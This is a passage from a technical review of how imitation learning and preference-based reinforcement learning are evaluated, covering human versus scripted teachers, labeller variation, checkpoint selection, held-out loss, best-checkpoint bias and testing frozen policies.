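| Walker-2D, medium replay data | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker-2D, medium and expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
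| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The first three rows are returns on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The others are success rates in per cent.

Most of the average gap of about three points comes from one dataset, Walker-2D with medium and expert data. The human column falls short by 22.3 points in total, and that dataset accounts for 17.3 of them. On the other six, the average gap is under one point. On the Walker-2D dataset, agents trained with ten human answers also did worse than agents with no reward information at all, so the answers seem to have hurt performance.

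The human results in this comparison are based on only about 70 answers, ten per dataset. Four people without a robotics background answered the queries for the four robot-arm tasks. For the walking robots, Luu and colleagues reused human answers that other researchers had published in 2023.

An eighth dataset, Hopper with medium replay data, is missing from the table. Luu and colleagues found that scripted answers didn't work there for any method they tried, even in large numbers, so they used human answers in their main experiment and scored 91.1. A test with only a scripted teacher would have made the methods look worse than they are with people, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Similar averages elsewhere therefore don't show that the two kinds of teacher are interchangeable.

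Cao and colleagues also tested their method with five volunteers, using a budget of 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window. It learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often, as it had with scripted teachers. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", so the volunteers could pick the clip with the larger number, as a scripted teacher does, instead of using their own judgement. The researchers also asked them to avoid ties, although B-Pref's results suggest that ties can help. The experiment is therefore a better test of an interface and a realistic budget than of human judgement.

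### Variation between people

When the teachers are human, training runs vary with the teacher as well as the seed. People notice different things, make different mistakes, work at different speeds and sometimes want different behaviour. Christiano and colleagues suspected that disagreement between contractors working on the same run was one reason human answers were less useful in the Atari games.

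Suppose that average results differ between people with a standard deviation of σ_P, and that runs taught by the same person differ with a standard deviation of σ_R. If P people each teach R agents, and the two kinds of variation are independent, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{PR}}.$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between teachers and 10 points between training runs with the same teacher, the average over twenty agents taught by one person has a standard error of 10.2 points. With twenty people teaching one agent each, the standard error is 3.2 points for the same number of training runs. Extra runs with one person's answers reduce only the part of the error that comes from differences between runs, so the spread that Luu and colleagues report over five training runs gives little indication of what would have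 happened with other labellers.

Averaging over people creates its own problem when they disagree about what they want. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users, each a scripted teacher with its own weights on three traits. For Hopper and Walker-2D, the traits were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, and each user marked 50 clips as good or bad. For the other two robots, each user marked 100. The researchers then scored the finished policies separately by each user's weights.

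Policies for three or five groups of like-minded users did better on every robot than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The single policy was trained on answers that contradicted each other, and the separate policies had too few answers to learn from. Grouping still served some users poorly. On Ant, average satisfaction with the grouping method was 0.47 out of 1, but the worst-served 30% of users averaged 0.17, a difference that the mean alone doesn't show. These users were programs, and real people may disagree in ways that three weights can't express.

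### The number and source of demonstrations

The number of demonstrations matters most to behaviour cloning. In Ho and Ermon's Hopper test, GAIL far outscored cloning with four demonstrations, but only slightly with 25. The cloned policy earned about 1,000 with 11 demonstrations, 1,900 with 18 and 3,400 with 25, while GAIL stayed near 3,600 throughout.

Each of these demonstrations also contained only about 50 state–action pairs, although an episode of Hopper can last 1,000 steps. Researchers commonly get such data by subsampling, for example by keeping every twentieth pair, which leaves about 200 examples in four demonstrations instead of 4,000. Subsampling makes an easy task hard enough to tell methods apart, but it hurts cloning far more than GAIL, which can fill in the missing steps by practising. A reader who sees "four demonstrations" without the subsampling rate could easily conclude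 that cloning needs more recordings than it does.

A fair comparison should report the number of pairs, the number of episodes, and how much practice each method had. Twenty consecutive pairs from one walk are less useful than twenty from different situations, so neither the number of pairs nor the number of episodes is enough alone.

Benchmarks often use a policy trained on the true reward as the demonstrator, as Ho and Ermon did, because it can produce as many recordings as researchers need. Such a policy also makes the test easier than a human demonstrator would. It was trained to maximize the same reward that researchers later use for scoring, and it chooses each action from the same observation that the learner receives, so a similar neural network can in principle copy it perfectly. A person may act on memory or on something the robot's sensors don't record, and may handle the same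 situation differently on different days.

Data quality can change a cloning score more than the choice of algorithm does. Luu and colleagues cloned Walker-2D policies from two datasets, scoring 100.4 with a mixture of expert and half-trained behaviour and 19.2 with the practice record of a half-trained policy. For their tests on a real robot arm, people gave demonstrations by keyboard, and only about half of their attempts succeeded. Cloning copies the failures along with the successes, and the cloned policy lifted a banana in two of ten attempts and opened a drawer in four of ten. The video method used the same recordings, plus five human comparisons for the banana and ten for the drawer, and succeeded in eight attempts with the banana and seven with the drawer. Poor human demonstrations can therefore still be useful if the method has some way to distinguish successful attempts from failed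 ones.

### Curves of score against the amount of teaching

Because scores depend so much on the budget, a careful study reports results for several budgets. The researchers train separate agents with, say, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 answers and plot the average true return of each group against the number of answers. A horizontal line marks the score of reinforcement learning on the true reward, to show how much better the agents might do with perfect information. The plot shows how many answers a method needs to reach a given score, and whether the ranking of two methods changes with the budget. Most papers also show learning curves, which plot the score against steps of practice while the total budget stays fixed.

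They often do. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, compared PEBBLE with several methods built on it, using a perfect scripted teacher and ten runs each. REED, their own method, also trains its reward model to predict how actions change the state. SURF labels extra clips automatically, RUNE explores where the learned reward is uncertain, and MRN uses the policy's performance to improve the reward. A score of 1 means doing as well, averaged over training, as an agent with the true reward:

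| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | REED (contrastive version) | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

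On Cheetah-run, PEBBLE beats SURF by 0.30 with 500 answers and loses by 0.20 with 50. Both gaps are large for ten runs per method. SURF's score hardly changes with the number of answers here, so it leads only when answers are scarce. On Quadruped-walk, three methods tie at 1.10 with 500 answers but range from 0.31 to 0.83 with 50. A paper that reported only the 500-answer results would have shown no difference between them.

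Many offline studies probably test in this flat part of the curve. Luu and colleagues found that an ordinary preference method needed 50 to 100 answers to match the true reward on walking robots, where earlier work typically used up to 500. On robot-arm tasks it needed about 1,000, where earlier work typically used up to 10,000. It is also unrealistic to collect so many answers from people. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, B-Pref's largest number, 20,000 answers, would take someone 17 to 28 hours per agent, or 170 to 280 hours for ten training runs.

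The timing of the teacher's answers matters as well as their number. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. The learned reward had never been corrected on the kind of play that the agents later developed. Lee and colleagues found little difference between asking more questions early and asking more late, but in every schedule they kept asking as the agent learned. The choice of queries also matters. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE did better with queries about pairs of clips for which its reward model's predictions were uncertain than with random queries, even though the teacher called more of the uncertain pairs ties.

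Cao and colleagues reduced the usual 5,000 answers for robot-arm tasks in two ways. They either asked 5 questions per session instead of 50, for a total of 500, or kept 50 per session but held a session only every 20,000 steps, for a total of 1,250. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% in both cases, while their own method stayed at 85% or more throughout when it started from a reward written by hand or by a language model. Their method needed far fewer answers, but its agents had also received information about the task that PEBBLE's lacked, such as how far the robot's hand was from the object. Someone had to supply that information, and a count of queries does not include it.

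## Choosing which trained policy to test

Training produces many policies. Researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular points during training. They also repeat the training with different hyperparameters, which are settings they must choose, such as the size of the network or the learning rate (the size of each update to its parameters). With 25 combinations of hyperparameters and 20 checkpoints for each, there are 500 candidates, and the published score often comes from just one. The rule for selecting that policy can change which of two methods scores higher.

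### Tuning on a reward that is supposed to be unknown

The simplest rule is to run every candidate policy and keep the one with the highest true return. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this requires no extra information because the agent already receives the reward. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that the rule is circular in imitation learning. Researchers who knew the reward could train on it directly instead of imitating. The rule is still common, so many published scores come from agents chosen using a reward that the intended users would not know.

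Tuning by true return can leak quite specific information about the task. When Hussenot and colleagues tuned adversarial imitation, the options included the rewards −log(1 − D), which favours long episodes, and log D, which favours short ones. Someone who chooses between them by true return will tend to pick the one whose sign suits the task. Tuning then reintroduces the termination leak, even though the agent never sees a reward.

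To find out how well people could choose without the reward, Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks. Five tasks used walking or running bodies, from Hopper to a humanoid. In the other four, a robot hand had to turn a pen, move an object, open a door or hammer a nail. The three algorithms were behaviour cloning, a version of adversarial imitation close to that of Kostrikov and colleagues, and Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which rewards an agent for staying close to the demonstrator's state–action pairs. For each algorithm and task, the researchers trained 500 agents, using 100 randomly drawn settings with each of five seeds. They tested every agent 20 times during training and recorded its true return along with several substitutes:

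| Substitute for true return | What it measures | Must the policy run? | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in demonstrated states | No | Worse than state distance, but reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases |
| State distance | How far the states that the policy visits are from the demonstrator's | Yes | Best for all three algorithms |
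| Unfamiliarity | How badly a network trained on demonstrated states predicts a fixed random network's output on the policy's states | Yes | Good for walking bodies, poor for the hand |
| Learned reward | Return under the reward that the imitation algorithm built for itself | Yes | Usually worse than action error |

The state distance is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the policy's states to turn them into the demonstrator's:

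$$W=\min_{m}\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert.$$

Here x_i are the states that the policy visited, y_j are the demonstrated states, and m_ij is the share of all states that moves from x_i to y_j. Suppose a demonstrator passes through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A policy that lags slightly and visits 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 has a distance of (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.3. A policy that never leaves the start has a distance of (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

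The researchers then simulated 100 practitioners. Each one drew 25 of the 100 settings at random and picked the final policy that scored best on one of the measures. The researchers then looked up that policy's true return. In a second version, practitioners could also pick any earlier checkpoint. This almost always helped when they chose by state distance and the task left room for improvement.

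When practitioners chose policies by true return, those policies matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task, whichever algorithm they used. Some were clearly better, such as the cloned policies on the pen task. An algorithm that only copies shouldn't outperform the demonstrator, and Hussenot and colleagues attribute this result to the selection. Presumably, a few of the many imperfect copies have errors that happen to raise the return.

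Practitioners who used state distance to choose both the algorithm and its settings still got returns similar to the demonstrator's. On the hand tasks, however, every algorithm did much worse when the choice was based on a substitute measure instead of the true return. A benchmark score tuned on the true reward can therefore greatly overstate the return that a user without access to the reward would get.

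State distance probably did best because it reflects what the policy's actions lead to. Action error compares actions only in states the demonstrator reached. It also favoured behaviour cloning over better algorithms, since cloning minimises that error. The learned reward in adversarial imitation keeps changing, so its values can't be compared between runs or even between checkpoints. Rewards learned from preferences have the same weakness. PWIL's reward comes from a bound on the distance to the demonstrator, and Hussenot and colleagues suspect the bound is too loose.

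The experiments were favourable to state distance because the tasks supply the full state as a list of numbers and the demonstrators were good. With camera images, researchers first have to convert each image into numbers that they can compare, and staying close to a poor demonstrator doesn't guarantee success. Measuring the distance also requires running every candidate. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot, someone who watches a policy long enough to measure its states could usually count its successes too.

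### Why held-out error is a weak guide

Held-out error is the policy's error in predicting the demonstrator's actions in demonstrations kept out of training. It is popular in robotics because it needs only recorded demonstrations, but it doesn't measure the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues analysed.

Mean squared error can also favor the worse policy when several actions are right in the same situation. Suppose demonstrators avoid an obstacle by steering left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time. A policy that picks a side at random differs from the recorded action by 2 units in half the cases, so its mean squared error is 0.5 × 2² = 2. A policy that always drives straight ahead (0) hits the obstacle, but it is off by 1 unit every time, so its mean squared error is only 1.

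*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss can give a very bad policy. Its benchmark, robomimic, includes demonstrations by people who controlled simulated robot arms remotely. The researchers ran each of the 30 to 40 checkpoints from a training run for 50 episodes and reported the best one. In a task where the arm fits a square nut onto a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of episodes, and the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss in 2.7%. In a task where two arms pass a hammer from one container to another, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. For this test, the researchers held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of the usual 10%, so a larger held-out set did not solve the problem.

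In these experiments, the held-out loss was lowest early in training, between passes 100 and 300 of 2,000, but the success rate peaked much later. Choosing either the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the last checkpoint gave success rates 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint, depending on the task.

A larger and newer policy also had its lowest held-out loss before it performed best. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a low-cost robot arm to move a chess king between two squares named in a written instruction. They started from π0.5, a general-purpose robot model that other researchers had pretrained on images, text and robot data. They ran 1,000 trials per model in a simulator of the arm. With 100 demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the model never succeeded. With further training, the loss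 more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%.

The error of the predicted actions did fall steadily, but it hardly distinguished good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, the error was 22 to 24 mm for all five dataset sizes (100 to 10,000 demonstrations), while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. The comparison is slightly inexact because the errors come from models trained at a constant learning rate, while the success rates come from models that also had a "cool-down", in which the learning rate falls to zero over the last tenth of the updates.

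Checkpoints saved at a constant learning rate can perform much worse than the same run would after a short final cool-down. With 10,000 demonstrations, one checkpoint succeeded in 29% of trials before the cool-down and 60% after it. Training for the same total number of updates without a cool-down gave 49%. Kripner and Straka trained each configuration only once, so some smaller differences between their models may be due to the seed.

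### An arm that never starts

All of these comparisons took their success rates from a simulator. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, made the comparison on a real arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations: ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), which directly predicts a block of future actions; Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into actions; and SmolVLA and π0.5, which are pretrained models. Cowling then calculated the average action error of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 attempts on the robot.

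For each type of policy, lower error correlated with more success. The table gives rank correlations, which range from −1 (one ranking is the exact reverse of the other) to +1 (the rankings are identical). It lists Diffusion Policy twice because Cowling also trained a version on recordings trimmed to remove the pause before the demonstrator's first movement.

| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Correlation expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Attempts in which the arm never started |
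|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | 96% |

More demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate, so the correlations between the two may only reflect how much data each policy had. The number of demonstrations alone would produce correlations about as strong. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not detectably predict which one would do better.

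Across types of policy, those with lower errors tended to succeed less. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the five rows was +0.90. Ordering the rows from lowest to highest error also ordered them from least to most successful, except that two neighbours were swapped. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

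Some of this reversal comes from the way Cowling measured the error. Each policy's error covers the steps it executes before it plans again, which is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. Predictions further ahead are less accurate. Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer because both execute 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

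The difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 came almost entirely from whether the arm started moving. In many attempts, SmolVLA's arm stayed in its resting position until time ran out. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 73% for π0.5. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. They may even hide it, because the demonstrator holds still at the start of an untrimmed recording, and a policy that never moves predicts those frames correctly.

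Trimming the pauses raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, although its held-out error looked slightly worse. The trimmed recordings contain different frames, so the two errors aren't strictly comparable. Lighting also affected the results. Cowling ran the main tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations, and under brighter light the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2 of 50. Held-out recordings from the original sessions can't reveal a problem with new lighting either.

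Held-out error was a better guide to success once the arm had started moving. For SmolVLA, it had a correlation of −0.81 with success in attempts where the arm moved, but −0.18 with how often the arm started. The amount of training data may again explain much of the −0.81 correlation, since it covers checkpoints trained on different numbers of demonstrations. Cowling recommends reporting both the share of robot attempts in which the arm never starts and the success rate among the rest.

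The study also helps explain why held-out loss rose in the chess experiment. Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 learn by removing noise that the training program has added to recorded actions, and their loss is the average error in doing this across all noise levels. As a network memorises its training actions, it pulls unfamiliar noisy actions towards them, so it removes noise less accurately from new recordings. The policy's final action can still improve. In Cowling's runs, the held-out loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose two- to fivefold while the error of their final actions fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these runs a tenth of the way through.

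Cowling ran only the final checkpoint of each training run on the robot. The results therefore apply to choosing between policies, seeds and amounts of data, but they don't show how well held-out action error would work for choosing a checkpoint within a run. The results also come from a single task on a single arm.

### Weighting errors by how much they matter

Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, developed a score that still uses only recordings but gives more weight to errors that are likely to ruin an attempt. It needs a set of successful held-out recordings and works as follows:

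1. At each recorded step, compare the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones. Do this separately for quantities with different units, such as position and rotation. Call the difference δ.
2. Find the most similar states in the recordings and measure how much the recorded actions there differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold η. It is strict where successful actions are nearly identical, for example when placing an object precisely, and loose where they vary, as when the arm moves through open space.
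3. Give the step a score of 1 if δ is within the threshold. Otherwise the score falls exponentially with the relative excess. If there are several quantities, combine their scores in a way that gives the lowest ones more influence.
4. Multiply the step scores together as the recording proceeds, and average the running product over all steps.

With a single quantity, the formulas for the step score p_t and the score S of a recording with T steps are

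$$p_t=\exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1,\;0\right)\right),\qquad S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u.$$

Suppose a recording has five steps, each with a threshold of 2 cm. Policy A matches the recording exactly except at the second step, where it is off by 6 cm. Policy B is off by 1.5 cm at every step. A's average error is 1.2 cm and B's is 1.5 cm, so A is better by average error. In RACE, A's second step scores exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, and the running product stays at 0.14 for the remaining steps, so A's total is about (1 + 4 × 0.14)/5 ≈ 0.31. B stays within the threshold and scores 1. If A had made its mistake at the last step instead, it would have scored 0.83, because the first four steps would have counted in full.

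An experiment with a simulated robot supports the idea behind this weighting. The researchers disturbed a trained policy either slightly throughout the task or strongly at the critical moment when the robot aligns a lid with its box. Both disturbances changed the average squared error by about 2.5%. The slight one lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%, while the strong one lowered the success rate by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

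Kim and colleagues then used RACE to rank 12 checkpoints from each of 80 simulated training runs, ten for each of eight two-armed tasks. With ten held-out demonstrations as references, the average rank correlation with true success was 0.83 for RACE, 0.52 for held-out loss and −0.22 for squared action error. The best checkpoint was among the top three ranked by RACE in 75% of runs, and among the top three ranked by held-out loss in 59%. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.93 for the correlation of held-out loss. When the references were successful recordings of another policy with added noise, RACE's correlation was still 0.78, while that of held-out loss fell to −0.47.

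Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 attempts on real robots. They tested ten checkpoints of a diffusion policy on three tasks and ten checkpoints of π0.5 on three others, with 30 attempts per checkpoint on each task. For both policies, RACE ranked the checkpoints more accurately than the other measures did. For the diffusion policy, held-out loss and squared action error ranked them in nearly the reverse of their true order.

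RACE has its own settings, such as how many similar states to use. The main results use different settings for each task, and using the same settings for all the simulated tasks lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69. Tuning these settings by measured success would bring back the circularity and require the trials that the score is meant to save. RACE also doesn't estimate how often a policy will succeed, so Kim and colleagues advise testing the selected checkpoints on the robot. And because it checks predictions only in recorded states, a policy that gets stuck at rest could probably still score well.

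### A comparison that depended on the checkpoint

The choice of checkpoint can also affect conclusions about what makes a method work. The 2023 paper that introduced ACT included an ablation, which removed the method's encoder to see what it contributed. During training, the encoder compresses each block of demonstrated actions into a short code, which is supposed to capture differences in style between demonstrations. At test time there are no demonstrated actions to compress, so ACT sets the code to zero. The paper reported that removing the encoder cut the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%. It did not give the ablation's training length, number of seeds or uncertainty.

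In *The Latent That Never Was*, Kang (2026) repeated the ablation with the original code and could not reproduce the fall. In an initial test with compressed copies of the training images, policies without the encoder scored 45.2% and those with it scored 26.0%. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, policies with the encoder led by 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6), so the encoder may help or harm somewhat. Kang tested training length, checkpoint selection and other possible explanations for the published result, but its cause remains unknown.

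The choice of checkpoint reversed one of Kang's comparisons between policies with and without the encoder, on a task where one gripper passes a cube to the other. At the last checkpoint, after 100,000 updates, policies with the encoder led by 4.4 points. At the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss of the same runs, they were 4.1 points behind. The original code selects checkpoints by that loss, which is prediction error alone for policies without the encoder but also includes a penalty on the amount of information in the encoder's output for policies with it.

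In shorter runs of 10,000 updates, selecting the checkpoint by held-out loss instead of taking the last one lowered the scores of policies with the encoder by 20 points and those of the others by only 2. But in Kang's own implementation of ACT, the same rule increased the encoder's lead from 6.2 to 10.4 points. The 4.4-point lead is also weak evidence for the encoder, because with three seeds its 95% interval extends about 21 points either way. Still, both rules were applied to the same training runs, so the 8.5-point swing came from the choice of checkpoint and the sampling error in testing it.

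### The bias of reporting the best checkpoint

Choosing by true return also causes a purely statistical problem if researchers report the same measurement that they used to choose. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.5, and that researchers test each one on 50 separate episodes. The measured rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.071. The expected value of the highest rate is approximately

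$$p+c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of episodes per checkpoint, and c_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 checkpoints, c_K is 1.87, so the best measured rate averages 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.071 ≈ 0.63. The exact binomial calculation gives the same figure. In 88% of such studies, the best checkpoint would appear to succeed at least 60% of the time, although none of them does.

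Running more episodes per checkpoint reduces the bias. With 500 episodes, the expected maximum is 0.54. Averaging the maxima over more training seeds makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias, because each run's maximum is too high by about the same amount.

The bias also favours whichever method has more candidates. If one method saves 5 checkpoints and another saves 40, and each checkpoint has a true success rate of 0.5 and is tested on 50 episodes, the best score will average 0.58 for the first method and 0.65 for the second. The second method appears seven percentage points better only because it saved more checkpoints.

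Real checkpoints are rarely all equally good, and the bias is smaller when one is clearly the best. It also shrinks as success rates approach 0 or 1, where scores vary less by chance. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between 80.7% and 2.7% in Mandlekar and colleagues' nut task, but it may have added several points to mid-range robomimic scores.

Testing all checkpoints from the same starting states makes their scores vary together, which reduces the part of the bias that comes from easy or hard starts. However, the highest-scoring checkpoint may just happen to suit those starts, and repeating the test from the same starts won't reveal this. The original ACT evaluation script always uses the same 50 starting positions, so Kang drew new ones.

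### How to choose fairly

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by fixing a selection rule before they see any test results. The rule might be to take the last checkpoint after a set number of updates, or the one with the smallest state distance. It should use only information that an eventual user would have. It should also apply the same measure to every method, unlike the loss in the original ACT code. If the rule is to take the last checkpoint, the training schedule should include a cool-down for methods that benefit from one.

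Choosing by measured success is sometimes legitimate, for instance when a person can judge a few dozen attempts but can't supply a reward at every step. The researchers should then run the chosen policy on fresh episodes and report only those results. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the first round takes 1,000 episodes, and another 50 for the winner bring its expected score from 0.63 back to 0.5.

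Competing methods should also get equal tuning budgets, meaning the same number of settings, checkpoints and test episodes. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives the example of SimPLe, a method for learning Atari games from about two hours of play. Its developers reported that it outperformed an older method called Rainbow, but other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. Even equal budgets can favour a method with few settings to tune, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest comparing methods' sensitivity to their settings as well as their best performance. One way to do this is with their simulated practitioners, which give the score someone can expect after trying 25 settings.

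Castro also recommends tuning on one set of tasks and comparing methods only on another. Early work on Atari tuned on five games and reported results on the rest, but researchers now often tune and report on the same games. For imitation learning, separate tasks also remove the circularity, because researchers tune with the true reward only on tasks where they could have it.

In Hussenot and colleagues' experiments, settings chosen on other tasks worked better when more tasks were used to choose them. But even when every other task in the group was used, they did worse than settings chosen by state distance on the task itself. Settings for behaviour cloning carried over best, and the hardest tasks, the humanoid and moving an object by hand, benefited least. Choosing settings on other tasks will often give lower scores than tuning on the test task, but those scores are closer to what a new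 user would get.

Mandlekar and colleagues followed this approach, with no tuning, for their hardest simulated task, in which an arm assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it, and for all their tasks on a real robot. On the real arm, they also tested only the last checkpoint, in 30 attempts per task. The policy lifted a cube in 96.7% of attempts, moved a can in 73.3% and hung the tool in 3.3%. In simulation, where they reported the best of 30 checkpoints, the same method hung the tool in 67.3% of episodes. The robot, the camera images and the demonstrations changed along with the selection rule, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the choice of checkpoint.

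## Freezing the policy and running the test episodes

After choosing a policy, researchers freeze it and average its returns over many episodes, which is called on-policy Monte Carlo evaluation. According to *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023), calculating the expected return exactly is reasonable only when they know the environment's rules and the task has few states, as in some of Freire and colleagues' diagnostic tasks.

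### Why learning stops before the test

If the agent keeps learning during the test, its score mixes the results of many policies. Suppose its return rises steadily from 0 to 3,000 over 100 episodes. The average is 1,500, which is only half the finished policy's return.

In some methods the policy changes within an episode. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling by giving positive or negative feedback as they watched. The agent updated its network whenever feedback arrived and also every ten time steps, about twice a second. Warnell and colleagues wanted each piece of feedback to change the agent's behaviour at once, so a trainer could correct the agent mid-game. The score of such a game depends on the trainer as well as the agent.

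This makes their main result harder to interpret. After seven minutes, the agents' average score exceeded the trainers', and six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that outplayed them. But the scores come from the 15 minutes in which people were still teaching. The trainers could only approve or disapprove, not move the character, so the agents might have played just as well alone. Testing frozen copies of the agents would have shown whether they did.

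### TAMER and the trainer who falls silent

Deep TAMER extends an older method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested TAMER on Tetris and Mountain Car. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the person's response to each action in each state, and always takes the action with the highest predicted response. It does not use the task's own reward.

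Ideally, the test would measure how well the agent meets the trainer's own standard. Knox and Stone considered this "impractical to impossible" and instead scored the agents by the environment's reward, which was the number of lines cleared in Tetris and minus one point per step in Mountain Car. They told the trainers to aim for the highest environmental reward to bring the two standards closer.

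TAMER updates its predictions only when the trainer presses a key, so the policy freezes when the trainer stops giving feedback. Most of the nine Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. From the sixth game on, most agents played with a fixed policy, so those games were in effect a test of the frozen policy. Scores still varied because Tetris pieces appear at random. One agent cleared 809 lines in the ninth game, which added about 90 lines to the nine-agent average. That is more than the agents' entire average in the third game, which was 66 lines.

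### When scores during learning are the right ones

Knox and Stone also added up the reward over every episode of a Mountain Car run, which shows how many steps the agent took while learning. They compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned for the best total after three episodes and the other after 20. From the sixth episode on, the second version did about as well as the TAMER agents, which people had trained. TAMER still had the better total after 20 episodes because its agents took fewer steps at the start, although a test of the frozen policies at the end would have shown roughly a tie.

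The total is the right measure when attempts are expensive or dangerous. Knox and Stone give the example of a car that should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers. The total also suits an agent that will keep learning while people use it. If a laboratory trains an agent once in simulation and then uses only the finished policy, early failures do little harm and testing the frozen policy is more informative. The total does not include the trainer's time, which may be the largest expense.

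Researchers can test frozen policies and still follow an agent's progress by saving copies of its policy at regular intervals. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, did this with feedback that 50 people had given in an earlier study. Each person had guided an agent for 5 minutes in a bowling game and for 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek. The agent then learned without the person, from a reward model fitted to the feedback, for another 15 minutes in bowling or 50 in each of the other games. Ji and Chen saved the policy every minute in bowling and every two minutes in the other games. Each session therefore gave five policies from the guided phase, plus 15 from the later phase in bowling or 25 in the other games.

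The later copies were essential because all the methods that used human feedback continued from the same guided agents and differed only in how they turned the feedback into a reward. With feedback from all 50 people, a separate preference-based reward model for each person did slightly worse in the treasure hunt than the older method, which predicts the feedback values directly. Combining the 50 models by vote gave the best results in every game. The agents also received the games' own sparse rewards during the guided phase, so their scores don't measure learning from human feedback alone.

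### Settings to fix before the first episode

Freezing the network's weights doesn't fully determine the policy, because many training programs keep both the latest weights and a running average over recent updates. The average smooths out the effect of the last few updates, so the two sets can earn different scores. Researchers need to say which set they tested.

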